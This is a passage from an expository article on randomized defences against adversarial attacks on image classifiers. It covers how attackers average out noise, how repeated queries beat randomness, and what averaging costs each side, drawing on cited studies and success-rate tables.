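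*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses no randomness. It keeps the label but alters the scores to lead the attacker in a wrong direction. Each answer requires one network run, a gradient calculation and a small optimisation. With 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 31% of CIFAR-10 images against this defence, compared with 81% under input noise of 0.01 and 47% under random scaling.

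### Attackers can average too

The main objection to noise defences is that an attacker can average the noise away. An attacker with a copy of the network usually follows its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image has the most effect. The gradient from one noisy draw is unreliable, but averaging the gradients from many draws gives a useful direction.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applies this to two defences. One randomly switches off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten draws at each of many steps reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, with no pixel value changed by more than about 8 brightness levels. The other defence, by Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes and pads the image. Their strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed a broader one as computationally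 impossible. Averaging reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier all ten times it was run.

An attack that averages over too few noise draws can make a defence look robust when it isn't. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), evaluators typically average 10 to 30 draws, but should use enough to approximate the average over all noise. The number needed depends on the defence. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain beyond ten draws, and in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) averaging did not strengthen the attack. It is safer to keep raising the number until the attack stops improving. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) cautions that checking the usual list of warning signs can't rule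 out misleading gradients.

Averaging helps an attacker less if they can only send queries, because each repeated query takes the place of a new attempt. Qin and colleagues tested the Square attack and NES, which estimates the gradient from the scores, against input noise of 0.02. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack and data | Query limit | No averaging | 5 queries averaged | 10 queries averaged |
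| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| Square, ImageNet | 10,000 | 65% | 80% | 83% |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 | 24% | 23% | 22% |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 times the number averaged | 24% | 30% | 31% |

With a fixed query limit, averaging helped the Square attack but not NES on ImageNet, which had fewer steps left. Dashtbani and colleagues report results less favourable to averaging. Against noise of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a Square attack that averaged ten queries at each of 1,000 steps succeeded on 83% of images. In a separate test without averaging, the attack succeeded on 90% with up to 10,000 single queries.

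Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has only a limited effect, because part of their theorem's bound on the attacker's error remains however many queries the attacker averages. But this is an upper bound, so the real error may be much smaller, and the theorem can't guarantee that an attack will fail.

An attacker can also submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake, which requires no averaging or search (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*). If a single draw returns the correct label, "penguin", 80% of the time, there is only an 11% chance that ten submissions all return "penguin". Taking a majority vote over 25 draws reduces the error rate to about one in 2,700 if chihuahua is the only rival, but an attacker who makes a thousand submissions still has a 31% chance of getting at least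 one error.

Lucas and colleagues propose using the same noise for every prediction, so that resubmitting an image gives the same result. Under a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, smoothing with fixed noise was as robust as with fresh noise once each prediction used about five draws. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining draws near the image, not from randomness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it. As with RCP1, however, the guarantee needs fresh noise, because an attacker who learns the fixed noise can search for an image that the classifier gets wrong under that noise.

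### What averaging costs each side

Defenders reply that averaging multiplies the attacker's work. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) measured a related quantity, the number of attack steps. Fewer than 20 steps gave the attacker's label a probability of 0.8 without randomness, while 20 steps gave it at most 0.6 with randomness, and less than 0.05 against the strongest defence.

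*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects the time an attack takes as a measure of robustness. A defence that takes ten seconds to break is no safer than an equally robust one that takes one second. The paper's attacks took between 100 and 10,000 steps. With ten draws per step, that is 1,000 to 100,000 gradients per image. A gradient takes roughly as much computation as three ordinary network runs, so attacking one image takes the equivalent of about 3,000 to 300,000 runs. Certifying one image with the usual settings takes about 100,000 runs.

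As with SmoothLLM, the defender must also run the extra draws on every harmless input. At ten draws per answer, answering a million users takes ten million runs. An attacker who wants only a few successes can easily average over ten draws. A certificate holds however much computation the attacker uses, because the smoothed classifier's label doesn't change within a correctly certified radius.

The reply is stronger if the attacker has to pay for every query. For the NES attack on CIFAR-10, averaging ten queries raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 1,448 to 5,763 and the success rate from 52% to 66%, with a query limit ten times as high. The operator also has to run the network for each query, but can charge for queries, limit them or look for suspicious patterns. Dashtbani and colleagues argue that the extra queries make an attack easier to detect. Qin and colleagues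 counter that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, which forces the operator to store and compare a long history.
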